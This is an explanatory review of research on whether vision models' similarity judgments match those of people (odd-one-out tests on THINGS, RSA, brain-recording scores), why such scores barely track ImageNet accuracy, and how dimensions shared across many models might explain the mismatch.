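# Human-alignment scores and task performance in vision models: does shared structure explain the mismatch?

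## How likeness to human vision and classification accuracy are measured

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, which other software can use to name the object in the picture or to find similar pictures. Researchers usually rank vision models by how often they name the object correctly. A smaller line of work, with roots in psychology and neuroscience, scores them on likeness to people, meaning whether images to which a model gives similar numbers also look alike to a human observer. The two scores mostly do not rise together, although one would expect them to. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared a wide range of models and found that classification accuracy predicted almost nothing about agreement with human similarity judgments. Many models that label images about as well as people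 do score low on likeness to people.

The mismatch could mean that accurate models organize the visual world in an unfamiliar way, or that they share much structure with people but the scores give it too little weight. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing exactly what the scores compute.

This likeness is usually called representational alignment, which is easily confused with value alignment, the project of building AI systems that act in keeping with human values. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* and leave open whether progress on one would help with the other. A model with a perfect likeness score would sort pictures as people do, but a system built on it might still not do what people want.

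### Representations and classifiers

A vision model passes an image through many layers of arithmetic, each of which outputs a list of numbers. The list from a late layer, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long, is the model's representation of the image. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per number, where similar images should have nearby points.

Take a toy model with only two numbers per image. It places a dog at (2, 1), a cat at (2, −1) and a truck at (−2, 1). The first number separates the animals from the vehicle, and the second separates the dog from the cat. To get a label out of such a point, a linear classifier keeps one list of weights $w_c$ and one constant $b_c$ for each class $c$, and chooses the class with the highest score:

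$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \,(w_c \cdot x + b_c)$$

With weights (1, 1) for "dog", (1, −1) for "cat" and (−1, 0) for "truck", and all constants at zero, the dog's point scores 3, 1 and −2, so the label is "dog". The same weights also label the cat and the truck correctly. Correct classification requires only some set of weights that gives the right class the highest score. It doesn't require comparing the dog's distance from the cat with its distance from the truck, which is the comparison the alignment scores are based on.

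### The odd-one-out task

Most of the human data in this field come from THINGS, a collection of object photographs. To build it, Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) systematically sampled 1,854 object concepts from the concrete, picturable nouns of American English and gathered 26,107 images of them, at least 12 per concept. For the similarity data, crowd workers saw three images at a time, each of a different concept, and chose the one most unlike the other two. The answer is obvious for some triplets, such as cat, dog and candelabra, but not for others, such as knife, table and candelabra.

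People don't have to rate similarity with a number in this task, so differences in how they use a rating scale don't matter. The third image also provides context for the comparison. A dog and a cat clearly belong together when the third image is a truck, but perhaps less clearly when it is a wolf. Averaging over many third images gives the probability that people group two objects together, which is a general measure of how alike the objects seem.

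The first release held 1.46 million responses from 5,301 workers. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) raised the total to 4.70 million responses from 12,340 participants. This is still a small sample of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 images. Few of the sampled triplets compare objects within a category, such as three kinds of bird, because most random triplets mix animals with tools and furniture.

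A model takes the same test without any instructions. For each pair of images in a triplet, researchers compute the cosine similarity of the two representations,

$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The pair with the highest value counts as the matching pair, and the image left over is the model's odd one out. For the toy vectors, each of length √5, the dog and the cat come to (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, the dog and the truck to (−4 + 1)/5 = −0.6, and the cat and the truck to (−4 − 1)/5 = −1. The dog and the cat match, and the truck is odd. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets in which this procedure lands on the image that the person chose.

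Computing this score involves choosing a layer and a similarity measure. For classifiers that had learned ImageNet's labels, Muttenthaler and colleagues tried both the last layer and the one before it and reported the better result. They preferred cosine similarity because it nearly always did at least as well as the dot product $x_i \cdot x_j$, but the later paper *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* defines the same score with the dot product. The two measures agree on the toy triplet but can disagree when one vector is much longer than the others, because a long vector has large dot products with almost any vector on its side of the space.

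Guessing gives 33.3%. The highest achievable score, called the noise ceiling, is well below 100% because people disagree and no single answer can match all of them. To estimate it, the THINGS team collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 random triplets and averaged the share of people who gave the most popular answer to each, which came to 67.22% ± 1.04%. Hebart and colleagues later got values between 67.7% and 68.9% from three such sets. They note that the method slightly overestimates the ceiling, since it assumes a model would pick whichever answer happened to be most popular in the sample.

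An odd-one-out accuracy of 50% is therefore better than it sounds, because it lies about halfway between chance and the ceiling. A model at the ceiling would predict people's choices better than most individual people could. Suppose 25 people split 15, 6 and 4 over the three images of a triplet. A model that gives the majority answer matches 60% of them, whereas two people drawn at random from the group agree only 42% of the time.

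When the same person saw the same triplet twice, their answers matched about 86% of the time. Memory probably inflates that figure, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later. Still, different people agreed only 67% of the time, which suggests that some of their disagreement comes from fairly stable differences rather than carelessness. A score that pools everybody's answers cannot show whether a model resembles any particular person.

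### Comparing whole tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, came out of neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare systems that have no parts in common, such as a monkey's brain and a human's. The trick is to compare the relations among images and leave the raw measurements aside. For $n$ images, one fills a table $S^A$ with the similarity of every pair according to system $A$, fills another table $S^B$ for system $B$, and correlates the two over the $n(n-1)/2$ distinct pairs:

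$$\mathrm{RSA}(A,B) = \mathrm{corr}\big(\{S^A_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{S^B_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Muttenthaler and colleagues use the Spearman correlation here, which compares only the rank order of the pairs. Their human tables come from experiments in which 20 people arranged pictures on a screen, placing less similar pictures farther apart. One experiment used 118 photographs, giving 6,903 pairs.

RSA and odd-one-out accuracy can give different results for the same model. Suppose, in an invented example, that people rate the similarity of the dog and the cat at 0.9, the cat and the truck at 0.2, and the dog and the truck at 0.1. The toy model gets the triplet right, but it ranks the dog as closer to the truck than the cat is. People do the reverse, so the Spearman correlation drops to 0.5. The triplet score depends only on which pair is most similar, while RSA also depends on the order of the other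 pairs, including pairs of things that have little in common.

Brain-based scores use recordings of neural activity instead of human judgments. Researchers either run RSA on the recordings or fit a regression that predicts the recorded response to an image from the model's representation of it. These scores also have noise and sampling problems. The brain-imaging part of THINGS-data covers thousands of images but only three people in the fMRI experiment and four in the magnetoencephalography experiment, which tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond. The scores also depend on which brain area is measured. Hebart and colleagues found that activity patterns matched people's similarity judgments mostly in the higher visual areas, so a good fit to early visual cortex need not mean a good fit to what people report.

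Error-consistency scores compare mistakes image by image, rather than comparing representations. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images by chance, and error consistency measures the agreement beyond that. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with 16 broad classes, in which convolutional networks (a common design of vision model) made very similar mistakes to one another, but their agreement with people was barely above chance. Low error consistency with people does not by itself show that a model's representation is unlike theirs, because the mismatch could also come from the classifier that turns the representation into a label.

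### Accuracy on ImageNet

Researchers measure classification accuracy mainly on ImageNet. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, each with a single label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of validation images for which the model's highest-scoring class is that label. It remains the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Top-5 accuracy allows five guesses, which makes some distinctions trivial. For example, a model can list all five of ImageNet's turtle classes without telling them apart. Multi-label accuracy allows one guess and counts it as correct if it names anything in the picture that human reviewers accept.

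Many models train on captions or unlabeled images, so they have no outputs for ImageNet classes such as "dough" or "bagel". To measure the accuracy of such a model, researchers use a classification probe. They freeze the model, compute its representation of every training image, and fit a linear classifier like the one above to those representations. They then use the classifier's accuracy on new images as the model's accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for every network in their comparison that had not trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet. They use the term "linear probing" only for a different procedure, which linearly reweights the representation to fit human odd-one-out choices, whereas a classification probe uses no similarity judgments.

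The labels themselves are shaky. How shaky depends on who checked and what they counted:

| Who checked | What they found |
|---|---|
| The challenge's organizers, 2014 | about 0.3% of a sample of 1,500 test images wrongly labelled |
| Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | 5.83% label errors |
| Volkov and colleagues, 2026 | about 12% of labels wrong; 33.3% of images with several valid labels; 3.8% with none |

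Differences in method explain part of the spread. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues sent an image to human raters only if at least one of their models disagreed with the original label. This reduced the number of images to review from 50,000 to 24,889, but it missed any label error that all the models reproduced. Northcutt and colleagues likewise used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels before human review. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that experts who checked images the algorithm had not flagged still found a problem with 16% of them, though in more than half of those cases the problem was only that a second label was also valid.

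Volkov and colleagues found that corrected labels raise top-1 accuracy by up to 1.2% for models trained on ImageNet's own labels and by 5–6% for multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in words. A plausible reason is that the models trained on ImageNet's labels also learned the original annotators' habits. If so, a small lead in top-1 accuracy may reflect familiarity with ImageNet more than better vision.

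### What "human-level" has meant

The best-known human score on ImageNet comes from one person. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, found the task extremely hard for untrained people, who often do not know that the right class is on the list, so they trained two annotators. The first practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more with a top-5 error of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for that year's winning model on the same images. The second practised on only 100 images and had an error of 12.0%. Claims of superhuman accuracy in early 2015 used the 5.1% figure as the human benchmark.

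*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) made a more careful comparison five years later. It tested five people, all co-authors, who trained at length, wrote a labelling guide and could consult 100 example images per class while they worked. Their multi-label accuracy ranged from 91.9% to 97.3%, and the best model reached 95.5%. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored 99.1% and the best model 95.0%. People lost their points on animals. Of the ten images that all five got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs gathered by nearly the same method, every person stayed within about one point of their earlier score, while the best model fell to 89.6%.

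Models have improved since. Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of experts review all 676 apparent mistakes made by a 2022 model with 89.5% top-1 accuracy and 96.3% multi-label accuracy. The panel threw out 44% of them because the model's answer was acceptable or the image or its label was faulty, which raised the multi-label accuracy to 97.9%. That is slightly higher than the best person's score in 2020, but it was measured on a larger set of images and with more generous labels. About 40% of the remaining mistakes were answers that a person who knew the classes would find obviously wrong.

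So "matches human performance" is a fair description of the totals, though the humans were a handful of trained specialists with reference material at hand. The puzzle requires only that models be plainly good at the task, not exactly as good as people, and the leading ones are on any of these counts. The choice of people does matter when comparing the two scores. A model gains accuracy by telling apart 118 breeds of dog, which most people cannot do without study, but it raises its odd-one-out score by agreeing with crowd workers who had no such training.

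## Accurate models with low alignment scores

The main evidence for the mismatch comes from Muttenthaler and colleagues' comparison of nearly 80 pretrained networks. The oldest was AlexNet, from 2012, and the largest was a vision transformer (a design that cuts an image into patches and compares every patch with every other) trained on about three billion labelled images. Some networks learned from ImageNet's labelled images, some from the same images without labels, and some from images paired with captions. Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy on the THINGS triplets was 0.099. The square of that correlation is about 0.01, so a straight-line fit to one score accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other.

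A few of the networks show what such a correlation looks like:

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, giant | 3 billion labelled images | 89.0% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 with cosine softmax | ImageNet | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| VGG-13 | ImageNet | 69.9% | 52.2% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 50.5% |
| CLIP, large vision transformer | 400 million captioned images | 83.9% | 46.7% |
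| ResNet-50 with label smoothing | ImageNet | 77.6% | 45.8% |
| SwAV | ImageNet without labels | 74.9% | 42.3% |
| Vision transformer, large | ImageNet | 75.1% | 37.0% |

Chance in the last column is 33.3% and the noise ceiling is about 67%. AlexNet gets almost half of the ImageNet validation images wrong, yet it agrees with people more often than CLIP does. The giant vision transformer has the highest score in both columns, so high accuracy doesn't rule out a good alignment score. But among networks with 75% to 78% accuracy, odd-one-out scores range from barely above chance to nearly the best in the table.

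To check whether triplet tests suit classifiers, Muttenthaler and colleagues built 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs whose classes fall into 20 broad groups. Two images in each triplet came from one group and the third from another, so the labels determined the answer without human judgment. Accuracy on these triplets had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy. Better classifiers find the odd one out more often when category membership decides it, but they are hardly any better at predicting which grouping a person will prefer.

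### What moves the odd-one-out score

The design choices that affect each score help explain the near-zero correlation. Many of the networks in the comparison differ in only one respect, which allows fairly clean tests of individual choices.

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared ResNet-50s (standard convolutional networks with 50 layers) that differed only in the training objective, which is the quantity that training tries to minimize, or in how it was regularized. Their ImageNet accuracies were all within about one and a half points of each other, but their odd-one-out accuracies varied more. Odd-one-out accuracy was 50.9% with the usual objective, softmax cross-entropy. It fell to 45.8% with label smoothing, which trains the network to assign a little probability to every wrong class, and rose to 52.8% with cosine softmax, which scores classes by the angle between vectors and ignores their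 length. The odd-one-out test also compares angles, which may explain why cosine softmax scored higher.

Changing the architecture, by contrast, affected ImageNet accuracy much more than alignment. Sixteen architectures trained with the same objective ranged from 71.7% to 80.8% on ImageNet, but their odd-one-out scores were all similar. NASNet-Large, the most accurate of them on ImageNet, beat the older Inception-V1 by seven points there but by little more than one on the odd-one-out task. The number of parameters did not predict odd-one-out accuracy either. Much of the progress on ImageNet has come from better and larger architectures, so it is not surprising that alignment scores have not improved as much.

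Networks trained without labels can also be more accurate but less aligned with human choices. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learn to give two altered copies of a photograph similar representations and to push different photographs apart. Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg also learn similar representations for altered copies, but don't push different photographs apart. All five use a ResNet-50. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 are less accurate on ImageNet than the other three (66% to 70%, compared with 72% to 75%), but they match human choices about 47% of the time, compared with about 42% for Barlow Twins and SwAV.

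Training data also affect alignment. A small vision transformer trained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet scored 40.3% on the triplets. The same design trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, scored 46.2%, although its accuracy on the standard test was less than one point higher. But among the networks trained on images and text, the more accurate ones had lower odd-one-out scores. This relation became slightly positive after the researchers reweighted the representations to fit human choices, though the correlation across all networks stayed weak.

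Even within a single network, the layer with the higher alignment score can be worse for learning new tasks. In networks trained with ordinary softmax cross-entropy, the last layer, which holds the class scores, had a higher alignment score than the layer before it. But when Muttenthaler and colleagues used the two layers to learn 12 new classification tasks, the earlier layer almost always performed better.

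The researchers found the same patterns outside THINGS when they repeated the analysis with RSA on two sets of photographs that people had arranged on a screen. Accuracy was again uncorrelated with alignment among the ImageNet networks and negatively correlated with it among the image-text networks. The training objective and data again mattered for alignment, while architecture and size did not.

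An older study had suggested the same. Roads and Love (2020), in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, collected judgments from 5,572 participants for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In each trial, a participant saw a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Each answer implies 13 statements of the form "the query is closer to this image than to that one", and a network's triplet accuracy is the share of these statements that its distances satisfy. Chance is 50%. An algorithm chose many of the surrounding images from the query's 500 nearest neighbours, so the data contain far more fine comparisons than the random THINGS triplets.

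Of the 12 networks that Roads and Love tested, ResNet-50 had the highest alignment score, at 75.2%, and the much deeper ResNet-152 did no better. The older VGG-16 scored 74.4%. Inception-ResNet-V2 scored only 65.2%, even though its ImageNet accuracy is almost nine points higher than VGG-16's in the versions that Muttenthaler and colleagues used. A model fitted directly to the human judgments reached 80.7%, so all 12 networks had room to improve.

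Twelve networks is a small sample, and the Inception designs probably scored poorly because of how they were trained. Label smoothing was introduced with Inception-V3, and it lowered a ResNet-50's score by five points in the later comparison. In that comparison, Inception networks retrained with the plain objective scored about as well as the other designs. So the results of Roads and Love support the claim that accuracy doesn't bring alignment more strongly than the claim that complicated architectures harm it.

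### Judgments about distorted images

In the studies so far, people compared different objects. The conflict between accuracy and human alignment is sharper in studies where people judge how much a picture has changed after someone has blurred it, compressed it or added noise. Engineers need such judgments to evaluate image compression and restoration, and distances inside a neural network predict them better than older pixel-by-pixel formulas do.

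*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset called BAPPS, in which people saw a small image patch and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. If a share $p$ of the raters chose the first version, a network scores $p$ for choosing it and $1-p$ for choosing the second. The network's Perceptual Score is its average multiplied by 100. Disagreement among raters limits the score to 73.9, and a network with random weights scores 64.3, so all the trained networks fall in a narrow band.

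Kumar and colleagues trained 722 networks on small ImageNet pictures, varying depth, width, training time and several other settings. Perceptual Scores rose with accuracy up to a point, then fell. Among residual networks of different depths, a six-layer network scored highest, at 69.1. Across these networks and the standard networks beyond the peak, the correlation between accuracy and Perceptual Score was −0.84. A 200-layer network had about the same Perceptual Score as a three-layer one, although its accuracy was 45 points higher. During training, the Perceptual Scores of ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 also peaked within the first few epochs (passes through the training images), then declined as accuracy kept rising.

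The cause of these low scores remains unknown. One possible explanation is that good classifiers learn to ignore blur and noise, which don't change what a picture shows. Kumar and colleagues tested this by measuring how much farther from the original a network placed the patch that people judged more distorted than the one they judged less distorted. This margin did not correlate with the Perceptual Score across networks, and in ResNet-200 it stayed roughly constant during training while the Perceptual Score dropped. They also tested other similarity formulas, the best single layer of each network, smaller sets of classes, and reliance on fine image detail. Using fewer classes narrowed the gap between the small and large networks, but none of these factors explained the pattern.

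Vision transformers behave similarly. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested models from a large public collection on TID2013, a set of 25 photographs altered by 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They measured the distance between a model's representations of the original and the distorted picture, then correlated these distances with people's quality ratings. Larger models had lower correlations, and so did models that had seen each training image more often. Stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and regularization, both used to help classifiers generalize better, lowered the correlations further.

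It would be a mistake to combine these results with the odd-one-out results into one general law, because the tasks differ and so do the factors that improve the scores. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference on TID2013 when the total number of images seen stayed the same, whereas the larger ImageNet clearly helped on the THINGS triplets. Model size had no effect on the triplets and a negative effect on distorted pictures. The only finding common to both sets of results is that, among good classifiers, higher accuracy does not bring more agreement with people.

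### Brain recordings and scale

The best counterevidence comes from neuroscience. In 2018 Schrimpf and colleagues launched Brain-Score, a public benchmark that tests how well vision models predict neural recordings and behaviour, mostly from monkeys and people looking at objects. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the recordings better. This raised hopes that engineering progress would by itself produce better models of the brain. But Kumar and colleagues note that the correlation was already weaker among the most accurate networks, and Roads and Love saw the same levelling-off in the benchmark's rankings.

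Early comparisons had to use public networks, which differed in many ways at once. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) instead trained more than 600 networks, varying the architecture and the number of parameters and training images. The ventral stream is the chain of brain areas, from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT (inferotemporal cortex), that supports object recognition. For each area, they scored the networks by regression, fitting on 90% of the images and testing on the rest. For behaviour, they fitted a classifier to each network and compared its pattern of confusions with that of primates.

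Both kinds of alignment improved with training compute, but along different curves:

$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

$C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations, and a score of 1 is the highest that noise in the data allows. The neural curve flattens at 0.48. The behavioural curve has no ceiling below 1, and Gokce and Schrimpf predict that it will approach perfect alignment. But because the exponent is small, halving the remaining distance to 1 takes $2^{1/0.06}$, or roughly 100,000, times as much computation.

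The levelling-off extends beyond a few monkey recordings. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the work to eight datasets, including fMRI, EEG and magnetoencephalography in people. Alignment rose with pretraining and then saturated on all eight. Adding images helped more than adding parameters. Architectures that differed a lot after little training converged after extensive training. Well-known models such as CLIP and DINOv2 also followed the fitted curves, although they were not used to fit them.

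*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports more optimistic results. The researchers used the representations of vision models to predict the fMRI responses of people looking at natural scenes. ImageNet performance, alignment with the brain and alignment with the best-performing model all rose together. Most of the analysis covers a single family of convolutional networks, ConvNeXt, but the correlations remained, though somewhat weaker, when the researchers pooled 51 models from four families. In some higher visual areas, the typical model reached about 60% of the noise ceiling.

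Training data seems to separate the high and low ends of their ranking more than model size does. The ConvNeXts trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet cluster at the low end, and those trained on a version with about 22,000 classes cluster at the high end. A large ConvNeXt trained on the smaller dataset ranks among the very smallest ConvNeXts. This fits what Muttenthaler and colleagues found about data and model size. When bigger datasets raise both accuracy and alignment, the two will correlate across models even if neither depends on the other.

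*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* finds the opposite trend, using another method on recordings from the same high-level areas of monkey cortex that Gokce and Schrimpf used. Qian, Geisler and Wei looked at how a representation separates two classes, such as cars and planes. In the model's space, they found the line along which the two classes separate best. Each image's position on that line shows how clearly it counts as a car or a plane. They did the same for the monkey's neurons and correlated the two sets of positions image by image. A high correlation means that the same cars are borderline in both.

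Agreement between two monkeys was 0.57. Agreement between the monkeys and 43 ImageNet networks averaged 0.29, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to agree less (correlation −0.70). Networks trained on richer data agreed with the monkeys even less, averaging 0.24.

### What could reconcile the findings

Part of the disagreement comes from how much each score lets researchers fit the model to the data. Regression, as Gokce and Schrimpf and Yu and colleagues use it, can combine a model's activations with whatever weights best predict the brain response, so information that the model contains but barely uses still counts toward its score. The odd-one-out score and RSA use the model's own distances without such fitting. Qian and colleagues' correlation is stricter in another way, because it uses only the direction that best separates two classes. A model could therefore gain information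 that helps predict neurons while its arrangement of images becomes less like that of people or monkeys.

Some behavioural scores also have accuracy built into them. Error consistency is an example. Qian and colleagues derive an upper limit for it: if the accuracies of two observers differ by $d$, the score cannot exceed

$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}.$$

The limit is 0.45 with a 30-point gap in accuracy and 0.80 with a 10-point gap. So a model that catches up with people on a hard test has room for a higher consistency score, whether or not it has become more human-like in any other way. Comparing patterns of confusion, as Gokce and Schrimpf do for behaviour, probably has a similar bias, because a network that often fails to recognize the objects can hardly confuse them the way primates do. This may be one reason Gokce and Schrimpf's behavioural scores keep rising while odd-one-out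 scores do not.

The choice of models also matters. Gokce and Schrimpf included networks trained on as little as one image per class, and accuracy and alignment both rise from these weak networks to competent ones. Kumar and colleagues saw the same rise at the low end of their range. Muttenthaler and colleagues mostly compared finished, competent networks. The results are compatible if learning to recognize objects brings a network's representation closer to ours, while the last 10 or 20 points of accuracy add little alignment or reduce it. This explains only part of the disagreement, since Yu and colleagues still find a positive relation among good networks. Their use of regression and the large role of training data in their sample could account for that, but nobody seems to have checked by computing all of these scores on one common set of models.

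### Whether the mismatch is an artefact

The mismatch may come from the measurements rather than the models. The strongest reason to think so is that alignment scores correlate only weakly with one another. In *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) collected 69 scores for 80 models on Brain-Score. The average correlation between two scores was 0.198, and some pairs correlated negatively. They then added the odd-one-out score for the 42 models that had one. This score correlated more strongly with scores for V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, than with other behavioural scores or with scores for inferior temporal cortex (IT), a higher visual area. That is odd, because people's similarity judgments in THINGS match activity mainly in higher visual areas. With only 42 models the result may be a fluke, but it is a reason not to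 treat the odd-one-out score alone as the measure of how closely models resemble people.

Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem, because the scores that vary most dominate the average. Brain-Score takes the mean of a neural part and a behavioural part, and the behavioural scores vary more. Ahlert and colleagues found that the behavioural part alone explains 95% of the variance in the overall score, while the neural part alone explains 33%. The top two models overall ranked 71st and 75th on the neural part. When the researchers averaged ranks instead of scores, the new ordering correlated at 0.47 with the official one. A correlation between accuracy and overall Brain-Score therefore mostly reflects the behavioural scores.

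The alignment scores disagree with one another, which weakens any claim that accurate models are unlike people in general. But the mismatch remains even if the scores measure different things, because accuracy has a weak or negative relation with alignment in odd-one-out choices, arrangement tasks, judgments of distortion and one analysis of monkey neurons.

Noise is a smaller concern for the human judgments than for the brain data. THINGS has well over a million responses, so the sampling error of a model's score is a small fraction of a percentage point, far too small to explain the gap between 37% and 54%. Disagreement among people lowers the scores of all models but can hardly change their ranking. Brain recordings come from few subjects and neurons, so Qian and colleagues corrected for noise by splitting the neurons, and the units of each model, into halves. They divided the correlation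 between model and monkey by the correlation between halves of the same system, which shows how reliable each measurement is. The gap between 0.29 and 0.57 remained after this correction.

Brain scores can also fail to separate models. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, scored 47 models against fMRI from ten people watching short videos. In most brain regions, several quite different models were statistically tied with the best one. With regression, the top models predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's brain did, so by that standard the test left no room for improvement. Some of the levelling-off in brain alignment could therefore be a limit of the test. The results of Gokce and colleagues also suggest this, because the amount of neural data available for fitting the regression affected the score more than anything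 else they varied. The height of a plateau therefore depends partly on the size of the experiment.

Many of the networks also belong to the same families, which makes the correlations less certain. Twenty of the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues compared share the ResNet-50 design, eight are EfficientNets and eight are versions of CLIP. Yu and colleagues and Qian and colleagues both show that networks in the same family tend to have similar representations, so each additional one adds less information than an unrelated network would. If the 75 or so networks with a known ImageNet accuracy were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.099 would run from about −0.13 to 0.32. If they carried only as much information as 15 independent networks, it would run from −0.44 to 0.58, which includes fairly strong correlations. The 43 networks that Qian and colleagues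 compared come from 15 families, and the same adjustment to their correlation of −0.70 gives an interval that is still entirely negative, from −0.89 to −0.29.

Restriction of range can also hide a correlation. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it predicts performance much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall, than it would in the general population. Published vision models are similarly selected, because people rarely release models that perform poorly.

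Suppose that over all possible networks, good and bad, accuracy and alignment correlate at 0.6. Measure both in units of their standard deviation over this full population. Accuracy then accounts for $0.6^2 = 0.36$ of the variance in alignment, and other causes account for the remaining 0.64. Now take a sample in which the standard deviation of accuracy is only 30% of the full value. The other causes vary as much as before, but the contribution of accuracy shrinks to $0.36 \times 0.3^2 = 0.0324$. The correlation in the sample is

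$$r = \sqrt{\frac{0.0324}{0.0324 + 0.64}} \approx 0.22.$$

The relation between the two scores hasn't changed at all, yet the correlation has dropped from respectable to weak.

The figure of 30% is plausible. The ImageNet accuracies that Muttenthaler and colleagues list have a standard deviation of six to seven points, and a population that included tiny and half-trained networks could easily have one of 22. Under those assumptions, correcting the observed correlation of 0.099 for the restricted range gives about 0.31 for the full population. Selection could therefore be hiding a modest positive relation, like the one controlled scaling studies find when they include weak networks.

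The narrow range of accuracies can't be hiding a strong correlation, unless the networks are so closely related that the estimate of 0.099 is far off. The CIFAR-100 control used the same networks with the same narrow spread of accuracies, and its correlation was still 0.70. A narrow range also shrinks a linear relation towards zero but never reverses it, so it cannot produce the negative correlations among image-text models, in judgments of distorted images or in the monkey data. The narrow range is also the one that matters when choosing between two good models. Knowing that trained networks resemble people more than untrained ones do doesn't help someone choose between a model with 78% accuracy and one with 84%.

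## The structure that vision models share with each other and with people

One possible explanation for the mismatch is that accurate vision models have more in common with each other and with people than their alignment scores suggest. This explanation assumes that accurate models all contain some structure that resembles how people organize objects, and that this structure is enough to classify images well. It also assumes that each model has structure of its own, which a classifier doesn't need but which changes the distances between images and therefore the alignment score.

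The toy model with two numbers per image shows how this could work. Its dog, cat and truck lay at (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1), and its odd one out was the truck, the same as people's. A third number could record something irrelevant, such as whether the background is dark, and be 3 for the dog and the truck and −3 for the cat. The cosine similarity of the dog and the cat would then drop from 0.6 to −0.43, and that of the dog and the truck would rise from −0.6 to 0.43, so the model's odd one out would be the cat. A linear classifier could still label all three images exactly as before by giving the third number a weight of zero. Another model with a different irrelevant number would make different mistakes on triplets and be just as accurate at classification.

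If real models work like this, directions of variation that recur across many models (shared dimensions) should fit human judgments better than directions found in only one or a few (model-specific dimensions). Every accurate model should have the shared dimensions. Deleting the model-specific dimensions should raise alignment scores and bring different models' scores closer together, since these dimensions supposedly make the scores differ. Deleting shared dimensions should damage classification much more than deleting the same number of model-specific ones. This last prediction matters most because it is the only one that connects the shared structure to the task.

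### Finding dimensions that recur across models

The numbers in one model's representation don't correspond to those in another's, so they can't be compared one by one. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by working with similarities between images, as RSA does.

They used 162 models, of which 99 were convolutional networks and 51 were transformers. Some had learned from labels, some from unlabelled images and some from captions. Each model processed 22,248 photographs from THINGS, 12 for each object category, and the researchers took the representation $z$ from the layer just before the output. For every pair of photographs they then computed

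$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant $\sigma$, which they set separately for each model, controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The result is a table of about 247 million distinct pairs per model.

Next, they broke each table down into 50 dimensions by non-negative matrix factorization. This procedure gives every image 50 numbers, none of them below zero, chosen so that

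$$S_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{50} W_{ik}W_{jk}.$$

If one dimension has high values for animals, two animal photographs both have high values on it, and the product of these values adds to the photographs' similarity. Since no value is negative, no dimension can cancel the similarity that another adds. Factorizations of this kind tend to produce dimensions that people can recognize and name.

Each dimension is now a list of 22,248 values, one per photograph, so dimensions from different models can be compared directly. Mahner and colleagues measured how well two dimensions agree by squaring their cosine similarity. For each pair of models, an algorithm paired their dimensions one-to-one to maximize total agreement. A dimension's universality score is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models.

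This average needs a correction for chance because even unrelated lists of non-negative numbers have a positive cosine similarity, which is higher when the lists contain few zeros. The researchers therefore shuffled the order of the photographs in one model to remove any real correspondence, and used the remaining agreement as the zero point.

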